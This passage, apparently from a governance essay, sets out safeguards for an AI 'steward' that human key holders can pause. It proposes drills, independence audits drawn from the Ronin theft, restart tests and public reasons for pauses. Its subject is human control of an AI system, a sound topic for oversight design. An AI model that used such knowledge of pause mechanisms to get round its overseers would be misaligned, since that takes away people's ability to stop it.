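Larger exercises can test the other parts of the charter. In June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to an imaginary accident at a Romanian nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2025). World Nuclear News' *Pandemic adds to emergency exercise complexity* describes an earlier exercise in which many responders were working from home because of the pandemic. A steward's founders should deliberately create that kind of difficulty by telling four holders to ignore their phones.

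Exercises for AI incidents have mostly been discussions. In the first one that the US cybersecurity agency CISA held with private companies, which lasted four hours, participants looked for ways to share information and work together, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Discussions can reveal a missing plan, as the RAND exercises did, but they won't show whether a holder can find her key.

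In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, the security researcher Brian Donohue complains that organisations that run these exercises without a clear aim end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with no measurable result. The founders should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a pass, such as two signatures within forty minutes.

Someone other than the holders should write the scenarios. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories are privately rehearsing for a major AI incident. These rehearsals include how to educate Congress afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. A company has good reason to prepare for that, but people outside it would rather know how quickly it can switch the system off.

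### Audits of who really holds the keys

The Ronin theft shows why the founders should check that the holders are independent as well as available. Ronin required five of nine keys, but Sky Mavis held four of them. Another belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the same game. In November 2021, when the network had more users than it could handle, the Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions for it. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

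The thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, needed to trick only one Sky Mavis employee to get into the company's systems, and they obtained all five signatures from there. Nobody noticed the theft for six days.

An auditor of the nine holders should therefore ask who pays them, who stores their keys and who can sign on their behalf. Holders may also depend on the same adviser or security company without realising it. The auditor won't find every link in the paperwork, so they should also hire people to try to obtain two signatures dishonestly, using test keys that the steward ignores. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, since people forget to cancel them.

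### Restarts, reasons and signs of decay

Holders will be reluctant to pause the steward if they aren't sure it will restart properly. The annual one-day shutdown, which tests whether local staff can cope, should therefore also test the restart, including whether the steward takes account of everything people did while it was off. Before the steward takes office, the founders should rebuild it once from an encrypted copy, with the holders supplying the real keys.

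When holders publish their reasons after a pause, they should include their names, their evidence and any losses the pause caused. When an alarm doesn't lead to a pause, the holder on duty should publish her reasons too, so that there is a record of any failure to act.

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further. It argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they use emergency powers over AI, and that a laboratory's internal warning isn't enough without independent scrutiny. That is too strict for the chlorine case, where the holders may have only the laboratory's warning, but it is a good rule for the extension, when they have had three days to check. Pennsylvania's voters chose a similar division in 2021, though only after the pandemic had shown what governors could do with emergency powers. They limited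 a governor's emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

A design that passes all these checks can still decay. Deputies may start answering the drills for the holders, or the holders may extend every pause without discussion. Vacancies may stay open for months, and hospitals may let their emergency supplies run down. The inspectors should report any of these signs every year, and the charter should attach consequences to some of them. With twelve drills a year, a holder who misses ten or more should lose her key to her named successor. A holder who responds half the time has only a 2 percent chance of missing that many. The transfer should not require a vote, because colleagues who miss drills themselves would be reluctant to remove her.
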